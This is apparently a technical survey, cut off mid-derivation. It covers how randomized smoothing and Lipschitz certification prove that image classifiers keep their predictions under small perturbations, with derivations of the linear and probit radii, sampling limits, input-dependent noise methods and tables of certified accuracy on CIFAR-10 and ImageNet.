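# Combining randomized smoothing with Lipschitz certification: shared theory, hybrid methods and measured gains

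## Two ways to guarantee that small input changes leave a prediction unchanged

Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz certification are two ways to prove that a classifier's prediction stays the same when its input changes slightly. Lipschitz certification uses a bound on how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes a vote among the answers. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* that researchers first studied the two methods separately. Researchers later began to combine them.

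Both methods address adversarial perturbations, which are input changes, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make a classifier err. Many defences work only until somebody designs a better attack, whereas a proof that small changes leave the prediction unchanged remains valid. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that many of the defences accepted at one large machine-learning conference in 2018 were found inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced.

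A guarantee about small input changes needs a definition of "small". The usual measure is the ℓ2 distance, or straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the coordinates of two inputs. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel by its full range of 255 grey levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each, according to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A certified radius for an input x is a distance R such that no perturbation shorter than R changes the predicted class. The nearest input with a different prediction is therefore at least R away, and may be much farther. A certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so if the classifier is wrong at x, it is also wrong at every input within distance R, as Brau, Piras and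 colleagues (2026) remark in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

### The Lipschitz constant and the linear radius

Let f be a network that gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Its Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. This is the global constant. A local constant covers only pairs near one particular input, so it is never larger and often smaller. The margin M at x is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up.

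Tsuzuku and colleagues combined M and L into a radius. Take the predicted class A and any rival B, and move the input by δ. The vector of scores then moves by some vector v, no longer than L‖δ‖, and the gap between A and B changes by v_A − v_B. For a vector of fixed length this difference is largest when the two coordinates are equal and opposite and all others are zero, which makes it √2 times the length. So the gap shrinks by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. It was at least M to begin with, and it stays positive as long as

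‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L).

This radius is called linear because it grows in proportion to the margin. When the sign of a single score f(x) decides between two classes, the radius is |f(x)|/L, without the √2. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a finer version, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network only up to its last layer and then uses the distance between the last-layer weights of A and B.

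The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant L, so a large margin alone does not guarantee a large radius. Dividing all scores by 100 divides both the margin and L by 100, which leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

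### Bounding the constant of a deep network

Finding L is difficult. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing it exactly is NP-hard, even for two-layer networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), so no efficient general algorithm exists unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that approximating L to within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks. This is because one can build networks for which L is zero or nonzero depending on the answer to a hard problem, and any multiplicative approximation distinguishes zero from nonzero.

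An upper bound on L is easy to compute, though, and is enough for a certificate, since overestimating L only makes the radius smaller. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, together they stretch them by at most L₁L₂. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix lengthens any vector. ReLU has constant 1, so the product of the linear layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on L for the whole network. Tsuzuku and colleagues give similar rules for layers whose outputs are added or concatenated.

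The product is a valid bound but often too loose to be useful, because each factor measures how much a layer stretches its input in the worst direction, and the worst directions of different layers rarely coincide. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 100. For fifty such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1 and the bound is 10¹⁰⁰.

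Real networks show the same effect. On a small unregularised network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found their product bound about 40 times larger than their estimate of the global constant. Using local constants instead would have gained only a further factor of 1.13, so nearly all of the slack in the bound on L came from the multiplication. The gap grows much larger with depth. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared the product with the steepest slope they could measure at 200,000 images. The two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The measured slope is a lower bound on L and cannot certify anything, but Khromov and Singh argue that it is much closer to L than the product is. When they searched for steeper points by mixing the images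 at which a ResNet-18 was most sensitive, the slopes less than doubled.

One remedy is to give every layer a constant of at most 1, so that the product is at most 1 at any depth and the certificate M/√2 can be computed from the scores of a single forward pass. Such 1-Lipschitz networks mostly use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Because these matrices stretch no direction more than another, the slack in the example above does not arise. A penalty during training can keep the weights close to orthogonal. A formula such as the matrix exponential can turn unconstrained parameters into an exactly orthogonal matrix, but it adds computation to every training step. The optimiser can also be restricted to moving within the set of orthogonal matrices.

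Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margins gives certificates that are correct but close to zero, so the training loss also has to reward large margins. The Lipschitz constraint also limits the choice of architecture. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For years most systems stayed below about 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reached one to two billion by optimising directly over orthogonal matrices and replacing convolutions with plain shifts of features between neighbouring positions. They justified the shifts by proving that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry,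 equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift up to sign. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 1 was up to 8% better than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing puts no condition on the network at all. It starts from a base classifier, which can be any trained network f, and builds a smoothed classifier whose score for class k is an average over noisy copies of the input:

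g_k(x) = E[ s_k( f(x + ε) ) ], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, the noise level, to each coordinate. The simplex map s turns raw scores into non-negative class weights that sum to 1. Cohen and colleagues used the hardmax, which gives the top class weight 1 and the others 0. Each noisy copy then counts as one vote for its top class, and g_k(x) is the probability that the base classifier picks class k under noise. Softmax instead splits each copy's vote among the classes according to the network's confidence, so the averages are soft scores.

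Write p_A and p_B for the two highest smoothed scores, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. By working out the worst base classifier that could have produced the same votes, Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed prediction cannot change within

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The formula for this probit radius also holds for soft scores. It does not include the network's depth or Lipschitz constant, which is why smoothing was applied to ImageNet years before 1-Lipschitz networks gave useful results there. Unlike the linear radius, the probit radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

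The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may remain as fragile as before. Increasing σ does not necessarily enlarge the radius, because more noise obscures more of the image, the votes spread across more classes, and p_A falls. Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images because a network that has seen only clean images will not necessarily recognise noisy ones.

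### From votes to a radius

For a neural network nobody can compute p_A exactly, since it is an average over all possible noise. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY, which has become the standard:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
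3. Turn the count into a lower bound on the candidate's true probability, with a small allowed chance of error α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step draws a fresh sample because the class that wins a small sample has probably benefited from chance, and reusing the same votes would bias the estimate upward. If the first sample picks the wrong class, the bound from the second will nearly always fall below one half, and the procedure will abstain.

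The third step uses the lower bound that Clopper and Pearson devised in 1934 for yes-or-no counts. Given k votes out of n, the bound is the probability p at which the chance of getting k or more votes is exactly α. If the true probability were lower than p, a count this high would be even less likely. The bound therefore exceeds the true probability in at most a fraction α of runs, for any network and any number of samples. It applies only to hard votes. Soft scores are not counts, so they need other inequalities, which determine how much sampling reduces the radius.

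The fourth step avoids estimating p_B separately. The other classes together have probability at most 1 − p_A, so p_B ≤ 1 − p_A and the probit radius reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For example, if σ = 0.5 and about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes go to the candidate, the lower bound on the candidate's probability at α = 0.001 is 0.9, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64.

This shortcut can give a smaller radius, or none, when the votes spread over many classes. With σ = 0.5 and true scores p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, the formula with both scores gives a radius of about 0.26, whereas CERTIFY abstains because p_A is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) recommends the two-score radius for such cases, but this radius needs bounds on several classes at once, and the allowed error α has to cover all of them together.

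Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. A class with true probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so when the vote is unanimous, the lower bound on p solves pⁿ = α. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹ of this value is about 3.8, even a constant classifier, whose true radius is infinite, gets a certified radius of no more than 3.8σ. Adding samples raises this limit slowly: reaching 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes. Even with 100,000 samples, one certificate took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image in 2019, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network needs only one pass.

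### Certified accuracy and the average radius

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 at four noise levels:

| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | Ceiling (3.8σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
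| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% | 1.9 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% | 3.8 |

Every zero in the table is at a radius larger than its noise level can certify. Raising the noise makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers accuracy on clean images.

These figures are approximate, because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues derived a small correction for this. They certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5. With α = 0.001, their formula gives a true certified accuracy of at least 48.2%, at 99% confidence.

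The average certified radius summarizes the whole curve as the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. It is the main metric in much of the smoothing literature, including *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021). *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) makes a strong case against it. Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. The paper gives a toy example with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 200 samples per input. A classifier that always predicts the same class, and so is wrong on half the inputs, averages 0.913, while one that gets every input right with p_A = 0.9 averages 0.909. With 100 samples, the second classifier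 scores higher.

The bias has also affected practice. Sun and colleagues found that the training methods with the best averages on CIFAR-10 did worse on hard inputs than plain training with noise. Of ten papers in their survey that tuned the base model and claimed a new record, seven based the claim on the average alone and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius. A gain in the average is therefore weak evidence without the certified accuracies at each radius.

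### Deterministic, probabilistic and estimated certificates

The linear radius is a deterministic certificate, with no chance of error if L bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. The radius from CERTIFY is a probabilistic certificate, valid except with probability α over the noise drawn while certifying. If the bound on p_A is correct, no attack within the radius changes the smoothed prediction, so α is not the success rate of attacks. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction. It also separates complete methods, which settle every case, from incomplete ones, which may fail to certify a safe input. Linear and probit certification are both incomplete. In the survey's results, complete methods for general networks could not scale beyond models of CIFAR-10 size.

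Some published radii are only estimated certificates. They depend on a quantity that has been approximated, so they give neither a deterministic nor a probabilistic guarantee, however accurate they are on average. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) predicts the smoothing radius to avoid sampling. Its predictions exceeded the sampled radius on 19% to 23% of test inputs, by roughly 30% on average in those cases. Some of these larger radii may still be correct, because the sampled radius is itself conservative, but the method does not identify which.

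A Lipschitz certificate can fall into this class without anyone noticing. The power method, a common way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius, which is divided by L, too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the published code of GloRo, a well-known method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, but the team still found adversarial examples inside that radius. Gram iteration, a newer algorithm, bounds the norm from above, so stopping it early doesn't make L too small.

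## Why averaging over Gaussian noise makes any classifier Lipschitz

The average of a network's scores over Gaussian noise has a Lipschitz constant that depends only on the noise level σ and the range of the scores. The proofs assume only that the scores stay within a fixed range, so they don't require a bound on the network's own Lipschitz constant.

### The gradient of a Gaussian average

Let h(x), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the base classifier gives to one class at input x. With Gaussian noise ε as before, the smoothed score of that class is

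g(x) = E[ h(x + ε) ].

With hard votes, h jumps between 0 and 1 at the decision boundary and is flat everywhere else, so its own gradient is useless. The average g still has a gradient at every point. To find it, write the average as an integral over the noisy input t = x + ε. The integrand is h(t) times the Gaussian density at t − x, and x now appears only in the density, which is smooth. Differentiating the density with respect to x multiplies it by (t − x)/σ², which is ε/σ². Hence

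∇g(x) = (1/σ²) · E[ ε · h(x + ε) ].

Stein's lemma gives the gradient of the smoothed classifier g as an average of the noise vectors, each weighted by the score of the noisy copy of the input it produces. If copies shifted in some direction tend to score higher, g rises in that direction.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, also tried using the formula for attacks, because it estimates the gradient of g without differentiating the network. The attack was weak, and they suspect that the estimate is too noisy. Comparing vector lengths supports this explanation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a typical noise vector has length σ√3072 ≈ 55σ, and a single sample can contribute a vector of length about 55/σ to the estimate. The true gradient is never longer than 0.4/σ, as the next step shows.

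### A constant that depends only on the noise level

Take any direction u of length 1. The slope of g along u is u·∇g(x), which involves the noise only through u·ε. That is a one-dimensional Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, so write it as σZ, where Z is standard Gaussian. Then

slope along u = (1/σ) · E[ Z · h(x + ε) ].

The number of input coordinates has dropped out, since only the noise along u matters.

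Suppose first that the scores lie between −1 and 1. The average of Z·h is largest when h is 1 for positive Z and −1 for negative Z, and it then equals E|Z| = √(2/π). The slope is therefore at most √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ in every direction, so this bounds the Lipschitz constant of g.

Scores between 0 and 1 also lie between −1 and 1, so the same bound applies, but it is twice as large as necessary. Because Z averages to zero, subtracting ½ from h does not change E[Z·h]. The centred score h − ½ lies between −½ and ½, so the average is at most ½E|Z|, and the constant falls to

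L = 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40/σ.

For scores between any a and b, the same centring gives a Lipschitz constant of (b − a)/(σ√(2π)). The first Lipschitz lemma of Salman and colleagues omits the centring and gives √(2/π) for scores between 0 and 1 at σ = 1. This bound is correct but twice as large as necessary, so every radius derived from it is half as large as it could be.

A linear radius follows at once. The difference between the base classifier's weights for class A and class B lies between −1 and 1, so the smoothed difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ. It starts at p_A − p_B and stays positive as long as

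‖δ‖ < σ√(π/2) · (p_A − p_B) ≈ 1.25σ · (p_A − p_B).

### The probit scale

A slope of 0.40/σ is possible only where the smoothed score equals one half. A score of 0.99 cannot start to fall that fast, so a bound that accounts for this gives a larger radius.

For a fixed smoothed score p, the slope is (1/σ)·E[Z·h], where h assigns each noise outcome a weight between 0 and 1 and the mean weight is p. A unit of weight adds more to the slope where Z is larger, so the slope is steepest when h puts full weight on the outcomes with the largest Z and none on the others. This choice, h*, equals 1 where Z ≥ c and 0 elsewhere, and the cut-off c = −Φ⁻¹(p) makes its mean equal to p.

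No other h does better, because the product (Z − c)(h* − h) is never negative. Since h lies between 0 and 1, h* − h is at least 0 where Z ≥ c and h* is 1, and at most 0 where Z < c and h* is 0. The average of the product is therefore at least 0. Because h and h* have the same average, the terms containing c cancel, which leaves E[Z·h*] ≥ E[Z·h]. The set where h* equals 1 is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, which here is at right angles to u.

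Integrating zφ(z) from c to ∞, where φ is the standard Gaussian density, gives E[Z·h*] = φ(c) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The steepest possible slope at score p is therefore φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. This equals 0.40/σ at p = 0.5, 0.18/σ at p = 0.9 and 0.027/σ at p = 0.99.

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale of scores near 0 and 1, and its derivative at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), the reciprocal of the factor in the slope. By the chain rule, the two cancel:

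the slope of Φ⁻¹(g(x)) is at most 1/σ at every point and in every direction.

This is the second lemma of Salman and colleagues. A smoothed score on the probit scale is 1/σ-Lipschitz.

The probit radius from Cohen and colleagues now follows directly. A perturbation δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. Class A therefore stays ahead of class B as long as 2‖δ‖/σ < Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which gives the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Every other class starts at or below p_B, so overtaking A requires at least as large a perturbation. The proof assumes only that h lies between 0 and 1, so the radius also holds for soft scores.

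### How much the probit scale gains

The two radii come from the same scores, so they are easy to compare. The table uses σ = 0.5 and gives class B all the probability that class A does not have:

| p_A | Linear radius | Probit radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.63 | 1.55 |

The two formulas agree near p_A = 0.5 because the slope there can be as steep as the linear bound allows. Salman and colleagues say that their two lemmas give the same radius for small gaps, but this holds only with the centred constant. With the constant in their first lemma, the values in the linear column would be 0.25 at p_A = 0.9 and 0.31 at p_A = 0.99.

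The difference between the columns grows as the classifier becomes more confident. The linear radius cannot exceed 1.25σ, since the gap between two scores is at most 1. Sampling caps the probit radius at 3.8σ, which is still three times as high. A method that uses the linear formula therefore loses the most certified radius on inputs where the base classifier is most reliable under noise.

### Half-spaces and the limit of what scores can prove

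This radius is the largest that can be certified from p_A, p_B and σ alone. Suppose the base classifier is a linear two-class model that answers A on one side of a flat boundary and B on the other, and let x lie on the A side at distance t from the boundary. Under noise the classifier answers A with probability Φ(t/σ), so the probit radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) equals t at any noise level. Moving x slightly farther than t, straight towards the boundary, takes it to the other side, where B is the majority answer under noise. If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the boundary is 0.64 away, which is the figure in the table. With more classes, the worst case has two parallel boundaries, with A beyond one, B beyond the other, and the remaining classes in the strip between them.

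Cohen and colleagues derived the same worst case differently, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart. Here the two distributions are noisy copies of x and of x + δ. Both have the same σ, so the ratio of their densities at a point depends only on how far along δ the point lies, and the regions that separate them best are therefore half-spaces.

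A certificate can improve on the probit radius by using a further fact about the network, because real networks are not half-spaces. One such fact is a Lipschitz constant for the base network, which prevents its scores from jumping between 0 and 1. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses another, the distribution of the scores over the noise. Suppose a two-class network gives class A a score of exactly 0.55 on every noisy copy. No perturbation can change the smoothed prediction, but the average score alone certifies a radius of only σΦ⁻¹(0.55) ≈ 0.13σ, because a half-space that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest has the same average.

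Kumar and colleagues pick a series of thresholds and estimate the share of noisy copies that score at or above each one. Each share is the smoothed score of a yes-or-no function, so the probit lemma limits how fast it can fall. Adding up the limits gives a lower bound on the average score after a perturbation. In the example, a single threshold at 0.55 and 100,000 samples are enough. A standard inequality guarantees, with error probability 0.001, that at least 99.4% of all noisy copies reach the threshold. After a perturbation of length R, the average is then at least 0.55 · Φ(2.50 − R/σ), which stays above one half up to about R = 1.17σ, nine times the radius obtained from the average alone. The thresholds also gave clearly larger radii than the averages alone on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The worst case is now a staircase of parallel half-spaces, and the bound is again the best possible for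 the information used.

### From differential privacy to Lipschitz constants

According to Salman and colleagues, Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantees for smoothing with inequalities from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people. Differential privacy requires enough random noise that the published result would look almost the same if any one person's record changed. If the image is treated as the database, the same kind of inequality limits how far a small change to the image can shift a noisy classifier's average scores. These first guarantees were not stated in terms of Lipschitz constants. Li and colleagues obtained a stronger guarantee from information theory, and Cohen and colleagues then proved the tight one.

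In 2019 two groups extended the tight result from votes to any bounded score. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, wanted to protect saliency maps, which are pictures of how strongly each pixel influenced a prediction. They averaged the maps over Gaussian noise and proved that entry i stays above entry j under every perturbation of length up to ρ if

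Φ( Φ⁻¹(g_i) − 2ρ/σ ) ≥ g_j,

where g_i and g_j are the averaged entries. This is the probit radius with its terms rearranged. Entries of a saliency map do not sum to 1 as class probabilities do, so the result also shows that the guarantee never depended on the classes competing for a fixed total. Levine and colleagues report that their bound is much tighter than the one from differential privacy.

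Their experiments also show that a bound of this kind guarantees little when the scores use only part of the range from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, ordinary averaged maps gave vacuous guarantees even when the number of noisy copies increased from 50 to 8,192. Setting the largest entries of each map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging gave useful guarantees. Capping only the top 1% of entries at a common maximum worked almost as well. This suggests that a few extreme entries had set the scale and compressed the others into a narrow range.

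In an appendix, Salman and colleagues gave a shorter proof of the known radius, centred on Lipschitz constants. In their main experiments, they attacked the smoothed classifier during training and taught the base classifier to withstand the attacks. At radius 0.5, this raised the best certified accuracy from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. The formula and the certification procedure stayed the same, so the whole gain came from base classifiers with higher scores under noise.

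*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) turned the appendix's argument into a general recipe: choose a noise distribution, work out the Lipschitz constant of the average under a suitable distance, and divide the gap between the scores by twice that constant. The recipe also covers uniform noise and the ℓ1 distance. *ANCER* applied it to Gaussian noise with a different standard deviation σ_i for each coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its σ_i makes the noise standard Gaussian, so the probit lemma holds with constant 1 in the rescaled coordinates. In the original coordinates, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends furthest along the coordinates with the largest σ_i. The radius of the largest ordinary ball inside the ellipsoid depends on the smallest σ_i, so strong noise on only some coordinates does not enlarge it.

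The connection was standard material by October 2026, when Brau and colleagues published their tutorial on Lipschitz networks. They treat smoothing as another way to impose a Lipschitz constraint, using averaging instead of specially built layers. They derive the probit radius from the same formula they use for 1-Lipschitz networks. Each class score on the probit scale has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, so the difference between two scores has constant 2/σ, and dividing the margin by 2/σ gives the radius.

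### Noise levels that vary with the input

Using a single σ for all inputs is a compromise, and *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) explains why. Strong noise blurs details that the classifier needs near a decision boundary, while weak noise needlessly limits the radius that sampling can certify far from any boundary. Strong noise also shrinks compact class regions in favour of sprawling ones, so some classes lose more accuracy than others. Several groups therefore chose σ separately for each input and applied the usual formula, but the paper shows that their certificates had no valid proof.

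The probit lemma applies only when x and x + δ are smoothed with the same σ, because it bounds how fast a single function changes between them. If the noise levels differ, the two scores are values of different functions. When σ changes smoothly with x, the slope of the score gains a second term, the score's sensitivity to σ multiplied by the rate at which σ changes. A calculation like the one for Stein's lemma bounds that sensitivity by about √(d/π)/σ for inputs with d coordinates. For CIFAR-10 this is 31/σ, compared with 0.40/σ for the original slope, so the bound doubles if σ changes by only 0.013 per unit of distance.

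The number is large because, in high dimensions, nearly all noise vectors have almost the same length. With σ = 0.5 and 3,072 coordinates, about 95% of them are between 27.0 and 28.4 long. With σ = 0.475 the corresponding range is 25.7 to 27.0, so the two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap. Suppose a base classifier answers A for every point more than 27 away from x and B for every point nearer than that. At x, with σ = 0.5, class A wins about 98% of the votes. At a point right beside x that uses σ = 0.475, class B wins by a similar majority. Súkeník and colleagues proved that when σ differs between the two points, the worst case is a ball or everything outside a ball, instead of a half-space.

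Súkeník and colleagues also calculated how far σ may fall between two points before no certificate is possible, however close the points are. For a class with 99.9% of the votes, the smaller noise level must be at least 90.8% of the larger on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. The minimum is 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet. Meeting these limits does not guarantee a certificate, and certifying a useful distance requires noise levels that are closer still. The researchers constructed a valid method in which σ varies very slowly. It eased some of the problems of constant noise, but they judged that it still needed improvement.

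Another solution, from Eiras and colleagues, is to optimise the noise for each test input and store the region certified around it, so that later inputs inside that region get the same prediction. On CIFAR-10, with one set of ordinary noise-trained networks, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 51% to 77%. The guarantee is weaker than usual because the prediction for one input can depend on which inputs came before it. Each prediction also takes more computation as the number of stored regions grows. To avoid conflicts, the reported results count overlapping regions as abstentions.

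Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, avoid storage by running a cascade of smoothed classifiers, each with a fixed σ, in order from most noise to least. The cascade stops at the first classifier whose leading class has a clear enough majority and returns that class. A certificate has to cover the classifier that produced the result and all the earlier ones, because a perturbation could give an earlier classifier a majority for a different class. The probit lemma applies to each of them separately, and the smallest of the resulting radii is valid for the cascade. In one experiment, the cascade and a fine-tuned denoiser together raised accuracy on clean images from 30.6% to 72.5%, and certified accuracy at radius 2 from 12.6% to 14.1%.

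The cascade uses the strongest noise that yields a confident answer, which often does not give the largest radius. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026) train a second network to pick the best σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The original proof compares x only with points inside the certified ball, so σ must be constant within that ball but can vary outside it. To guarantee this, they smooth the second network too, with its own fixed noise level. Because its choice of σ is a class prediction, CERTIFY gives a radius within which the choice cannot change. A second run of CERTIFY gives a radius for the image's class at the chosen σ, and the smaller of the two radii is valid for the whole system.

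Each run receives half of the allowed error α, so the two together fail with probability at most α even if their errors are correlated. At σ = 1 with 100,000 samples, this split reduces an example radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288. Constant noise within the ball restores the certificate. Sun and colleagues credit their success to using a Lipschitz proof rather than the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but the choice of proof seems less important than they suggest, since the analysis by Súkeník and colleagues also returns to half-spaces whenever two points share the same σ.

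The measured benefit is smaller than the headline figures suggest. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, using 10,000 samples per certificate. The cascade and the dual system include fine-tuning, whereas the two fixed-noise models are off the shelf.

| Dataset | Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
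| CIFAR-10 | Fixed σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cascade | 76.5 | 39.2 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual smoothing | 70.5 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| ImageNet | Cascade | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet | Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

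Dual smoothing does better than the cascade at the middle radii. Its reported gain of 15.6% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is relative, and equals about 6 percentage points. The cascade does better on clean images and, on ImageNet, at radius 2. The advantage of dual smoothing over constant noise is that one system can certify some inputs at small radii and others at large ones. At every radius in the ImageNet table, some fixed noise level does better than dual smoothing, but no single level does better at all of them. Dual smoothing also increases the time per CIFAR-10 certificate from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds.

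## What changes when the base network is itself Lipschitz

A smoothed score falls as fast as the general bound allows only if the base classifier's class weight jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary. If the network has a finite Lipschitz constant, its class weight needs some distance to climb from 0 to 1, so the smoothed score falls more slowly. In 2023 Delattre and colleagues worked out how much more slowly. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) makes the same observation for σ = 1 and poses the same maximisation problem.

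Below, L is the Lipschitz constant of the class weights that the simplex map outputs, not of the raw scores it takes as input. Hard votes jump at every decision boundary, so they have no finite L even if the network has a finite Lipschitz constant. A gain from L therefore requires soft weights. Delattre and colleagues favour sparsemax, which replaces the raw scores with the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. Sparsemax never increases the distance between two score vectors, so L is at most the network's Lipschitz constant.

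### A ramp instead of a jump

Let h be the weight of one class, with values between 0 and r. The number r is the total weight that the classes share, which is 1 for softmax and ordinary sparsemax. Let g be the average of h over Gaussian noise ε, and let u be a direction of length 1. Stein's lemma gives

slope of g along u = (1/σ²) · E[ (u·ε) · h(x + ε) ].

Now pair every noise vector ε with its mirror image ε′, which has the same components except that the one along u is reversed. Both are equally likely, and u·ε′ = −u·ε. Averaging the formula over the pair gives

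slope = (1/2σ²) · E[ (u·ε) · ( h(x + ε) − h(x + ε′) ) ].

The two noisy copies in a pair are 2|u·ε| apart. The difference between their weights is therefore at most 2L|u·ε|, and it can never exceed r. Writing z for u·ε, which is a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, we get

slope ≤ (1/2σ²) · E[ |z| · min(r, 2L|z|) ].

A clipped linear ramp of width r/L reaches this bound. Along u, h increases at rate L from 0 to r, passing through r/2 at x, and is constant beyond both ends of the ramp.

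The ramp also gives the value of the bound without any integration. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, and the ramp has slope L within r/(2L) of its middle and slope 0 elsewhere. The bound is therefore L multiplied by the probability that the noise lands on the ramp:

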